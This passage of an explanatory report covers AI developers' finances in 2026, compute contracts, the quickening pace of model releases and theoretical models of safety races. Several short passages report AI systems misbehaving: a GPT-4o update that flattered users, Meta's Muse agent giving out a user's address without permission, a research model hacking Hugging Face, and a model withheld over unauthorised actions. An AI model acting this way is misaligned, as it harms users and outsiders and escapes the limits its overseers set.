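|---|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| SpaceX and xAI, merger | February 2026 | None raised | $1.25 trillion |
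| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic, Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| Anthropic, public offering | November 2026 | $81.3 billion | about $1.5 trillion |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta | 2026 | $490–520 billion of capital spending | Not applicable |

The last row adds up the three companies' forecasts from the start of the year: about $200 billion at Amazon, $175–185 billion at Alphabet and $115–135 billion at Meta. Not all of that money is for AI. Anthropic's February valuation also appears in an anonymous analysis, *Private Company Research Note*. Patience gives the terms of the November offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains on its cover that existing shareholders could sell alongside the company, so some of the money from the offering may go to them.

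OpenAI has not published accounts like Anthropic's, so outsiders have to infer its revenue from other figures. It gave staff about $6 billion in stock pay in 2025, which The Decoder puts at 46% of revenue, so its revenue was about $13 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute contracts at $730.4 billion, about 56 times its 2025 revenue. The ratio would be lower using 2026 revenue.

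AIStockWire found no cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts. OpenAI may be able to reduce many of them, or it may owe nearly all of the money. Investors therefore know much less about how OpenAI would cope with a fall in demand than about how Anthropic would.

### Revenue and losses in Anthropic's filing

A company files Form S-1 with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's first version, from 26 October, covered the period through the second quarter, and an amendment on 2 November added the third. The table draws on Tully; Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*; and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), *Anthropic, Amended*.

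| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million | –$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic earned less than 70 cents in revenue per dollar of compute in the last quarter of 2025. That ratio was much higher in the second quarter of 2026 because revenue had grown faster than the cost of capacity Anthropic had already reserved, as Zinner explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). The ratio fell in the third quarter, mainly because of expensive short-term compute. A $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations also helped turn an operating profit into a loss, but it used no cash.

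Adjusted operating income excludes that charge, stock pay and some other costs. By this measure, Anthropic earned $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, or 10% of revenue. Its third-quarter margin of 15% is higher than the 11% the press reported in October. Stock pay uses no cash, but it reduces existing shareholders' share of the company, so the adjusted figure makes the business look better than it is.

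Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, although its operating loss was only $693 million. Nearly all the difference came from *convertible notes*, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender provides $100 and can exchange the loan for ten shares, then worth $10 each. If the share price rises to $50, the loan is worth $500. Anthropic's accounting method requires it to record the extra $400 as a loss, even though it has paid nothing.

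Amazon holds all of Anthropic's outstanding notes, which Anthropic valued at $130.5 billion at the end of September 2026 and Amazon valued at $146.2 billion. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the increase in their value led to a $94.3 billion charge for Anthropic in the first nine months of the year. This loss reflects Anthropic's success with investors more than any weakness in its business, but it has a real cost for other shareholders because Amazon can get shares for much less than they are now worth.

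Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Most of this came from investors rather than customers. The company's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital goods because it rents most of its compute.

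Anthropic's ability to cover its costs also depends on current prices. Serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, while revenue was $16.3 billion. Customers paid almost $7 for each dollar it cost to serve them, so prices were far above marginal cost. But Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to research. If competition had halved Anthropic's prices and customers had bought the same amount, its revenue would have been about $8.1 billion, less than its compute bill.

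### How much compute Anthropic has promised to buy

Reports on the filing give totals from $475 billion to more than $900 billion for Anthropic's compute commitments, mostly because they count different things. The first five rows below add contracts one at a time, using figures from the October filing. The last row is Anthropic's own total from its 10 November amendment.

| What the total includes | Total |
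|---|---:|
| Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $269.4 billion |
| Also the SpaceX contracts, if they run to the end | $389.9 billion |
| Also contracts with the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda | about $475 billion |
| Also chip leases from Broadcom | about $636 billion |
| Also an estimate for Google chips to be delivered in 2028–2031 | $761–786 billion |
| All purchase commitments and leases, by Anthropic's count | $900.9 billion |

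Tully's $630 billion figure in Fortune covers seven contracts, and the fourth row has the same number of suppliers and nearly the same total. Tully adds that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion, which gives the $441 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, puts the Broadcom leases at $161.2 billion. Adding the minimum spending at the three large cloud companies brings the total to $430.6 billion, so these four suppliers account for almost all of the amount Anthropic can't cancel.

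Mowshowitz's figure of about $800 billion is close to the fifth row. The extra chips would cost an estimated $125–150 billion, depending on prices and on how many Anthropic receives. Anthropic left them out of its table of obligations in the October filing, so adding up the contracts in the text gives a higher total than counting only firm amounts.

The $900.9 billion is a broader count that includes an estimated $451.2 billion for leases Anthropic had signed but not begun by 30 September, as well as commitments it made after that date. AIStockWire counts only $671.5 billion for Anthropic because it keeps data-centre leases separate. It also marks $441.7 billion as non-cancellable, which supports Fortune's figure.

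Anthropic can end its "non-cancellable" contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and doesn't fix the breach. It can also cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives. It can't end the contracts just because it needs less compute. The amended filing raised Anthropic's minimum spending with Google by July 2033 to $121.3 billion, so if it had spent only $100 billion by then, it would still owe roughly another $21.3 billion.

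Of the $895.4 billion in commitments in the 2 November amendment, $213.8 billion was less firm, because it depended on conditions such as a supplier finding finance or came with a right to terminate. Only $4.3 billion of this less firm portion was due within a year, so Anthropic has time to see which suppliers can deliver.

The payments also stretch to 2045. Anthropic expects $70.7 billion to be due in the 12 months after September 2026, which it could pay from its existing cash alone. About $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. To keep earning $1.72 per dollar of compute, Anthropic would need revenue of about $183 billion a year, 2.7 times its third-quarter pace. Any new contracts would raise that figure.

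Customers have promised Anthropic far less than it has promised its suppliers. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Kahn, and many customers could reduce their usage or leave with little notice. Anthropic is offering lower token prices to businesses that commit to minimum spending for several years. In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) thinks the company can easily pay for its compute if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for products such as Claude Code is close to its limit.

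### Suppliers that finance their customers

Several of Anthropic's suppliers also invest in it. Google and Amazon are the clearest cases, because they sell it compute, own shares in it, offer its models to their cloud customers and develop competing models. Under a March 2026 agreement, Google bought about $10 billion of shares and may provide up to $20 billion more, depending partly on whether Anthropic meets revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares in April and may provide another $15 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of compute use.

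When a supplier invests in an AI developer, critics often call the deal circular, because the supplier's money can come back as sales. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer, which spends it on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company now owns shares in the developer and reports $5 billion of revenue, but none of that revenue came from an outside customer, so demand looks stronger than it is.

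Circular financing explains only part of Anthropic's spending. If Anthropic drew everything available under the 2026 agreements, Google and Amazon would have supplied $50 billion. Its minimum commitments to the two companies are $231.3 billion, so more than three-quarters of that would have to come from customers or other investors. Amazon's incentive is also clear without any circular revenue, because its holding in Anthropic was worth $238.7 billion in its accounts at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic had promised to spend with it.

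Broadcom lends to Anthropic more directly. It will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for its chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and settled the debt after five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. Anthropic gets chips without using cash up front, and Broadcom makes a sale but waits for payment.

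Outside lenders can join such arrangements too. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported deal in which lenders would provide about $36 billion to a separate company, which would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would protect the safest groups of lenders against a fall in the chips' value at the end of the lease, so it could lose money if newer chips made the old ones obsolete.

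The arrangement with SpaceX carries a different risk, because SpaceX is a rival and could withdraw the capacity Anthropic rents from it. After initial periods ending in January and March 2027, either company can end its agreements with 90 days' notice. WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reported the original terms in May 2026, and the contracts have since grown to as much as $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX delivers all of the capacity. PitchBook (2026) estimated, before the contracts grew, that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion.

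SpaceX would lose a lot as well. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was the unnamed customer behind $5.0 billion of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, 34.5% of the total. That money helps SpaceX pay for the data centres it uses to train xAI's models, so Anthropic is financing a competitor to get compute quickly. The two companies need each other for now, but Anthropic says it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, and xAI might want its chips back if its models became more popular.

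### How one failure could spread

OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion of compute contracts that AIStockWire tracks. Oracle has about $300 billion of these contracts, all from OpenAI. If either developer's revenue fell well short, the losses would spread first to the suppliers that depend on that developer.

Smaller suppliers depend much more on Anthropic than the large cloud companies do. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the yearly value of Anthropic's contracts with each supplier as a share of that supplier's revenue. The share was about 2% for Microsoft and 4% for Alphabet, but 39% for Broadcom, 63% for SpaceX and about 2,300% for Nscale, which has hardly begun to earn revenue and has planned most of its future business around Anthropic.

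Debt could spread the loss to lenders and other cloud companies. Suppose a small cloud company buys $10 billion of chips, using $8 billion of loans and $2 billion of its owners' money. Its only customer then leaves, and the chips can be sold for just $7 billion. The owners lose their $2 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion. If the lenders then sell the chips, the price falls again, which reduces the value of the chips that other cloud companies have borrowed against. Those companies may have to pay more for their next loan even if their own customers are still paying.

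Suppliers can also fail to deliver. By November 2026 Lambda had missed a deadline for securing a data-centre lease, which gave Anthropic the right to end a $34.9 billion contract. Nscale had not yet found the finance for up to $44.6 billion of capacity. Unsecured bonds issued by CoreWeave, a cloud company, yielded around 15%, a sign that lenders saw a serious risk of default. If several suppliers failed, Anthropic would have less compute than planned, and might have to keep paying high short-term prices or turn customers away.

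Large developers seem to have better access to money. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses Anthropic's case to argue that a lack of financing is unlikely to stop frontier compute from growing in the near future. This fits a company with large cash reserves and suppliers willing to lend to it, but it is less reassuring about suppliers that must borrow to build.

Investors could suffer even if no developer went bankrupt. If Anthropic's value halved, Amazon's holding would fall by roughly $119 billion, and Amazon would report a large loss. It could probably absorb the loss, since its cloud business would continue. An investment fund would have more trouble absorbing one. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, mentions a fund with about 18% of its assets in Anthropic.

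A failed developer's chips and data centres would still work. Its investors and lenders would lose money, but surviving developers could rent the equipment at a lower price, much as later internet companies used the cheap fibre left over from the crash of the early 2000s. The damage to AI development would depend on how long new construction stopped and whether research teams stayed together.

### How much revenue would repay the investment

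Narayanan and Kapur use a simple calculation to show why thin margins would be a problem for the whole industry. They take an estimate that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and suppose that they must recover the money over five years. The revenue they need is

$$\text{yearly revenue}=\frac{\text{investment}}{\text{years}\times\text{margin}}$$

To recover $4 trillion, companies need $0.8 trillion in profit a year, which requires $16 trillion in annual revenue at a 5% margin. Recovering $8 trillion at the same margin requires $32 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's economic output. These revenue figures depend heavily on the margin.

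| Margin | To recover $4 trillion | To recover $8 trillion |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | $16 trillion a year | $32 trillion a year |
| 10% | $8 trillion | $16 trillion |
| 15% | $5.3 trillion | $10.7 trillion |
| 30% | $2.7 trillion | $5.3 trillion |

The 15% row uses Anthropic's adjusted third-quarter margin. Even at that margin, the industry would need at least 78 times Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $68 billion.

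But this calculation probably overstates what is required. Narayanan and Kapur use a net margin, which they compare with those of airlines. A net margin is what remains after subtracting all of a company's costs, including rent for data centres or depreciation of those it owns. A company with a 5% net margin has therefore already covered the cost of its infrastructure, so requiring it to repay the investment from that 5% counts the same cost twice. The formula would be right for a margin calculated before infrastructure costs are subtracted, but such a margin would normally be much higher than 5%.

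Anthropic's accounts allow a different estimate. In the third quarter, the company spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure. If the whole industry spent the same share, it would need revenue of $1.4–2.8 trillion a year to pay $0.8–1.6 trillion for infrastructure. But some of what a developer pays for compute goes to electricity, staff and the supplier's profit. If only 60% of that spending repays construction, the required revenue rises to $2.3–4.6 trillion a year, about 2% to 4% of the world's output.

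This is far less than $16 trillion, but it is still 34 to 68 times Anthropic's current revenue. Some of the required revenue can come from outside AI developers' customers, because companies such as Google and Meta also use their data centres for search and advertising. If Anthropic kept growing at its third-quarter rate of 47% a quarter, it alone would reach $2.3 trillion a year in a little over two years. If it kept adding the same $5.4 billion to its quarterly revenue every three months, reaching that level would take about 26 years. The third quarter is consistent with either path, because revenue grew by a high percentage but by fewer dollars than in the quarter before.

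Price competition could also make total revenue irrelevant. If prices halved while compute costs and sales volume stayed the same, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute would fall from $1.72 to 86 cents. Such a company loses more money as it grows, unless it can serve more customers with its existing compute or use less of that compute for research. Narayanan and Kapur's warning about margins therefore still matters, even if their figures in the trillions are too high.

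Some investors doubt that the revenue will arrive. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, according to The Next Web. Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, linked the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. Two weeks later Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70–78 range it had proposed. Share prices reflect interest rates, politics and investors' mood as well as expected revenue, so neither event is good evidence of whether the investment will pay off.

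## Why a short lead speeds up product releases

Spending on AI infrastructure pays off only if customers keep buying better products. A model earns a premium only until a rival matches it, which gives developers a more immediate reason to release each one quickly.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a developer has a finished model that would earn an extra $10 million a week until a rival releases an equally good one, on a date the developer can't change. If that date is 26 weeks away, the lead is worth $260 million, and waiting six weeks to release the model costs $60 million, or 23% of that. If the date is only eight weeks away, the lead is worth $80 million, and the same wait costs 75% of it.

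The developer might use the six weeks to improve the model, but a short lead leaves little time for the improvement to pay off. Suppose the extra work would raise the premium by 40%, to $14 million a week. With the rival 26 weeks away, the developer would earn that for 20 weeks. It would make $280 million instead of $260 million, so it should wait. With the rival eight weeks away, it would earn $14 million for just two weeks, or $28 million instead of $80 million, so it should release the model now. Waiting *w* weeks out of a lead of *L* weeks pays only if it raises the weekly premium by more than

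$$\frac{w}{L-w}$$

For a six-week wait, that is 30% with a 26-week lead and 300% with an eight-week lead.

This assumes that the rival is already building its own model. If rivals could start copying only after the release, and needed eight weeks, the developer would get its eight weeks whenever it released the model. Waiting would then postpone the profit without reducing it. Frontier developers learn from each other's products but also work on similar models at the same time, so they fall somewhere in between. A developer that has fallen behind also has reason to hurry, since it may lose customers every week until it catches up.

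### Release intervals since 2024

The table lists the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since the start of 2024. It leaves out smaller models, models made only for coding and models that only invited customers could ever use.

| Half-year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May) | Claude 3 Opus (4 Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 Feb) |
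| Jul–Dec 2024 | o1-preview (12 Sep) | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (22 Oct) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Claude Opus 4 (22 May) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar) |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (about 23 Apr) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun) | Updates to Gemini 3 |
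| Jul–Dec 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (18 Nov) | Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 4 (by mid-November) |

Most of the dates for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI's list omits some launches, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI*, and the date for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

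Anthropic's average gap between flagship releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 58 in 2026, counting each gap in the year it ended. OpenAI's fell from 122 days to 91 and then 68. The 2024 averages are based on only three gaps across the two companies. Google's column lists only its main generations, which came 300, 104 and 238 days apart up to Gemini 3, with no clear trend.

The change since 2025 is modest and depends on what counts as a flagship. Anthropic released Fable 5 12 days after Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 is not counted, Anthropic's average gap between flagship releases in 2026 is 70 days instead of 58. A developer can also shorten the gaps by dividing the same progress among more versions. Anthropic called Opus 4.1 an incremental update.

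A few releases can easily look like a trend. The AI Track's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5 as It Pushes Toward an AI Super App* described OpenAI's release cycle as accelerating in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 came out about seven weeks after its predecessor. The next flagship took 11 weeks. By September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* said OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace.

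### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and it soon led most of LM Arena's categories. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told employees to delay other projects, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). PPC Land lists advertising, agents for health and shopping, and an assistant called Pulse among the delayed projects. Altman declared the code red even though, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*, OpenAI estimated at the time that ChatGPT handled 70% of the world's AI assistant activity.

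OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. The Verge's sources said the company had planned the release for later in December and moved it forward because of competitors (Briefly, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, disputed this, saying the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). OpenAI had worked on the model for many months, and business customers had tested it for several weeks.

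Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.2 in ten days, but it could have released a finished model sooner than planned. If The Verge's sources were right, the model came out at most 20 days early, on December 11 instead of at the end of the month. Those days might have been useful, because some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model (aggregoctt, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*).

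OpenAI's change in priorities is better documented than its change of release date. Simo confirmed publicly that the company had moved resources to ChatGPT and had used a code red to tell staff what to put off. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said the aim was to speed up improvement in particular areas of the models (Fortune (2025)). Gemini 3 therefore seems to have led OpenAI to bring some products forward and delay others, so users may have received a better chatbot sooner but a personal agent later.

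### The personal agents of 2026

Meta entered the market for personal agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or cancelling subscriptions without step-by-step instructions, three weeks before OpenAI. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September, and Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October.

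Journalists treated Dots as a response to Muse. The Information ran the headline *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse*. 卞 (2026) wrote in a Chinese report, *迎战Meta Muse！OpenAI将紧急推出个人AI助手*, that OpenAI was hurrying to prepare an assistant after Muse topped Apple's App Store within two weeks. Fried (2026) called Dots an answer to Muse in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*.

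But OpenAI probably could not have built Dots in three weeks, since each one has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI also presented Dots at its developer conference, and companies normally schedule such events well in advance. Muse may have influenced what OpenAI showed there without being the reason the company started building Dots.

Both products also had a common predecessor in OpenClaw, an always-on agent that people ran on their own computers and that had already made the idea popular. Meta says it took inspiration from OpenClaw but built Muse from scratch, and OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, according to InternetUA's *Meta та OpenAI просувають ШІ-агентів Muse і Dots для повсякденних завдань* (2026). Following the same example may be why Meta and OpenAI launched their agents within weeks of each other.

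OpenAI extended Dots to its $20-a-month plan and to Europe on 2 December (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). The headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, presents this as a move against Meta. OpenAI gave a different explanation to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*, crediting efficiency improvements for the wider release. Altman had said that Dots began on expensive plans partly because it needed a lot of compute. In September, OpenAI had also lowered usage limits for new subscribers to its $200 plan, which is consistent with a shortage of compute. Muse may have made OpenAI keener to reach more people, but the company still needed the capacity to serve them.

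Timing alone is weak evidence that one release caused another. Claude Opus 4.6 and the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day in February 2026, so neither could have been a reaction to the other's launch. Two of OpenAI's five flagships in 2026 came out within a week after one of Anthropic's. If OpenAI had picked its five dates at random, the chance of at least two falling in those weeks would have been about 13%.

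### What users gain

Competition can help users even when no single launch is a response to another. Subscribers to ChatGPT's $20 plan got the Dots agent 64 days after people on more expensive plans, at no extra charge. A monopolist would have had more reason to keep it on the expensive plans, because customers who wanted an agent would have had no alternative. Here they could have used Muse, which is free.

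Users also have more suppliers, and traffic on OpenRouter is increasingly spread among them, which suggests that users are taking advantage of the choice. Raman and colleagues think that competition could give users more real choice if the models' different strengths matter for their work. Prices have fallen too. Claude Opus 5 was released 45 days after Fable 5 and, according to Anthropic, came close to its intelligence at half the price.

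The gains between models can be large. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time. GPT-5 had scored 38.8% four months earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.3%. In simulated computer work, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks earlier, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. If the score is the share of tasks completed, Astra completes about twice as many tasks per hour.

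These tests measure how much better the new models are. Researchers can't measure how competition affected the release dates, because nobody knows when OpenAI would have released the same models without rivals.

The size of the benefit also depends on whether competition brings one release forward or raises the pace of progress. If a release comes 20 days early, users gain 20 days with a better product. If developers deliver equally large improvements every 60 days instead of every 90, users get about six a year instead of four, and their gain grows every year. The code red is at most evidence that competition brought one release forward, which is the smaller benefit.

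### Faulty and short-lived releases

Critics of rapid releases argue that users get products that aren't ready, and OpenAI has reversed some changes to its models. On 29 April 2025 it rolled back a GPT-4o update, announced four days earlier, because the model had become too agreeable. In June it withdrew a version of o4-mini after less than a week, when its automated monitoring flagged more of the model's content. In January 2026 it accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 would think on its Extended setting, and did not restore the earlier level until 4 February.

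It is unclear whether pressure from rivals caused any of these faults. The two withdrawals happened within six weeks of each other in spring 2025, and OpenAI's notes list no others over the next 14 months, even though it released flagships more often. This is some evidence against the idea that faster releases lead to more failures. However, the notes omit several launches, so they may also omit some faults.

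Mistakes by personal agents can be harder to reverse than changes to a chatbot, where OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within days. Meta's Muse agent gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace and invited them there without the user's permission, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Meta can't undo that disclosure. It also ended an internal trial that used human contractors to handle calls, after employees raised privacy concerns.

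Frequent releases burden users even when the new models work well. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT 119 days after launching it. Anthropic's notes describe five ways software written for Claude Sonnet 5 can break on Sonnet 5.5, which came out 90 days later. If a business spends $20,000 testing and adapting its software for each new model, moving from four releases a year to six costs it another $40,000 a year. The business can skip a release only while the developer keeps the older model available.

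### Other reasons for faster releases

Developers also release models sooner because they have more compute, better tools and AI that writes much of their code. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs.

Faster research could by itself explain the shorter gaps between Anthropic's flagship releases. From March 2024 to September 2025, the releases came an average of 96 days apart. If research at Anthropic became 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimated, and each release contained as much progress as before, the gap would fall to about 50 days. The average in 2026 was 58 days, so there is no need to assume that competitors also pushed Anthropic to release unfinished work.

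Competition may still be an indirect cause. Developers buy more compute and adopt AI tools partly because they expect their rivals to do the same. Without competitors, Anthropic might have the same tools but less money and less reason to use them so intensively. Competition, compute and the quality of AI tools have all increased since 2024, so release dates don't show the effect of each.

### Why developers hold strong models back

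Competition does not always lead a developer to release a strong model as soon as it works. Anthropic considered its Mythos models too good at cybersecurity tasks to release publicly, according to TechYes' *Anthropic releases claude fable 5 mythos*. From 7 April 2026, it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to invited organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public 63 days later, with safeguards that pass questions on some topics to the less capable Opus 4.8.

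OpenAI has also restricted or delayed models. It gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first, with extra safeguards, after one of its internal research models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*). In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that the model might take unauthorised actions. Less than a day later, it launched Dots on the older GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could therefore delay a model and still release a major product on time.

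Anthropic waited nine weeks, longer than the eight-week lead in the example. The company may have expected to stay ahead for longer, or cared about something other than the premium.

Waiting can also be profitable when an accident would be expensive. Suppose the developer with an eight-week lead faces a 5% chance of an accident that would cost it $2 billion, and six weeks of work would reduce the chance to 1%. Waiting saves an expected $80 million and gives up $60 million of profit, so the developer should wait. But if half of the $2 billion would fall on other people, the developer would save only $40 million and would profit more by releasing the model now, even though waiting would be better for everyone combined.

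Developers also have commercial reasons to restrict a release. A developer that is short of compute can serve a few customers who will pay well, and limiting access makes it harder for rivals to distill the model. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell how much of a delay is due to caution.

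## Testing and safety commitments under competitive pressure

AI developers have short leads over their rivals, and each week a developer spends testing a finished model shortens its lead by a week. A developer that tests more than its rivals can therefore lose customers. Theorists studied this problem long before ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both explained in published safety policies how a rival's behaviour could change their own.

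### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's choice of safety. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

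A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.4, team B has 1.0, enmity is 1, and both teams know these values. With full precautions A would score only 0.4, and B could overtake it by choosing a safety just below 0.6. A therefore lowers its safety to 0.4, which raises its score to 1.0. B could match that only by dropping every precaution, so it gains nothing by trying. A wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. If B's capability were 1.3, A would lower its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90%. The leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so close races are the most dangerous.

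The calculation changes if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *se*ε/μ. But it would have won anyway with a probability of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals this cost, at

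$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or they keep full safety if this number is above 1.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race in which μ is 2, so capability can affect the score twice as much as precautions can.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
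| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more information. However, extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and they rarely win.

Frontier developers have several close rivals and can see one another's benchmark scores, so their position resembles the more dangerous cases in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries. But in their model, sharing would also bring the teams' capabilities closer together, which gives the leader more reason to cut precautions. A shared technical base could have both effects.

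### Which assumptions matter

The model's predicted risk depends heavily on how bad it is to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a promise by the winner to share its profits. A promise that makes losing half as bad has the same effect as halving *e*, which lowers the risk with five fully informed teams from 67% to 45% in the table. AI developers that come second can usually keep selling their models, so *e* should be well below 1 for them, unless they expect the leader to gain a permanent lead.

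Whether developers cut corners also depends on whether a careful team can survive a careless one's accident. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that skip precautions move faster and save money but risk a setback that wipes out only their own earnings. Suppose two careful developers would split a $100 million prize equally. If one cut corners, it would win the whole prize unless it had an accident. With a 40% chance of an accident, it would expect $60 million and cut corners, but with a 60% chance, it would expect $40 million and be careful.

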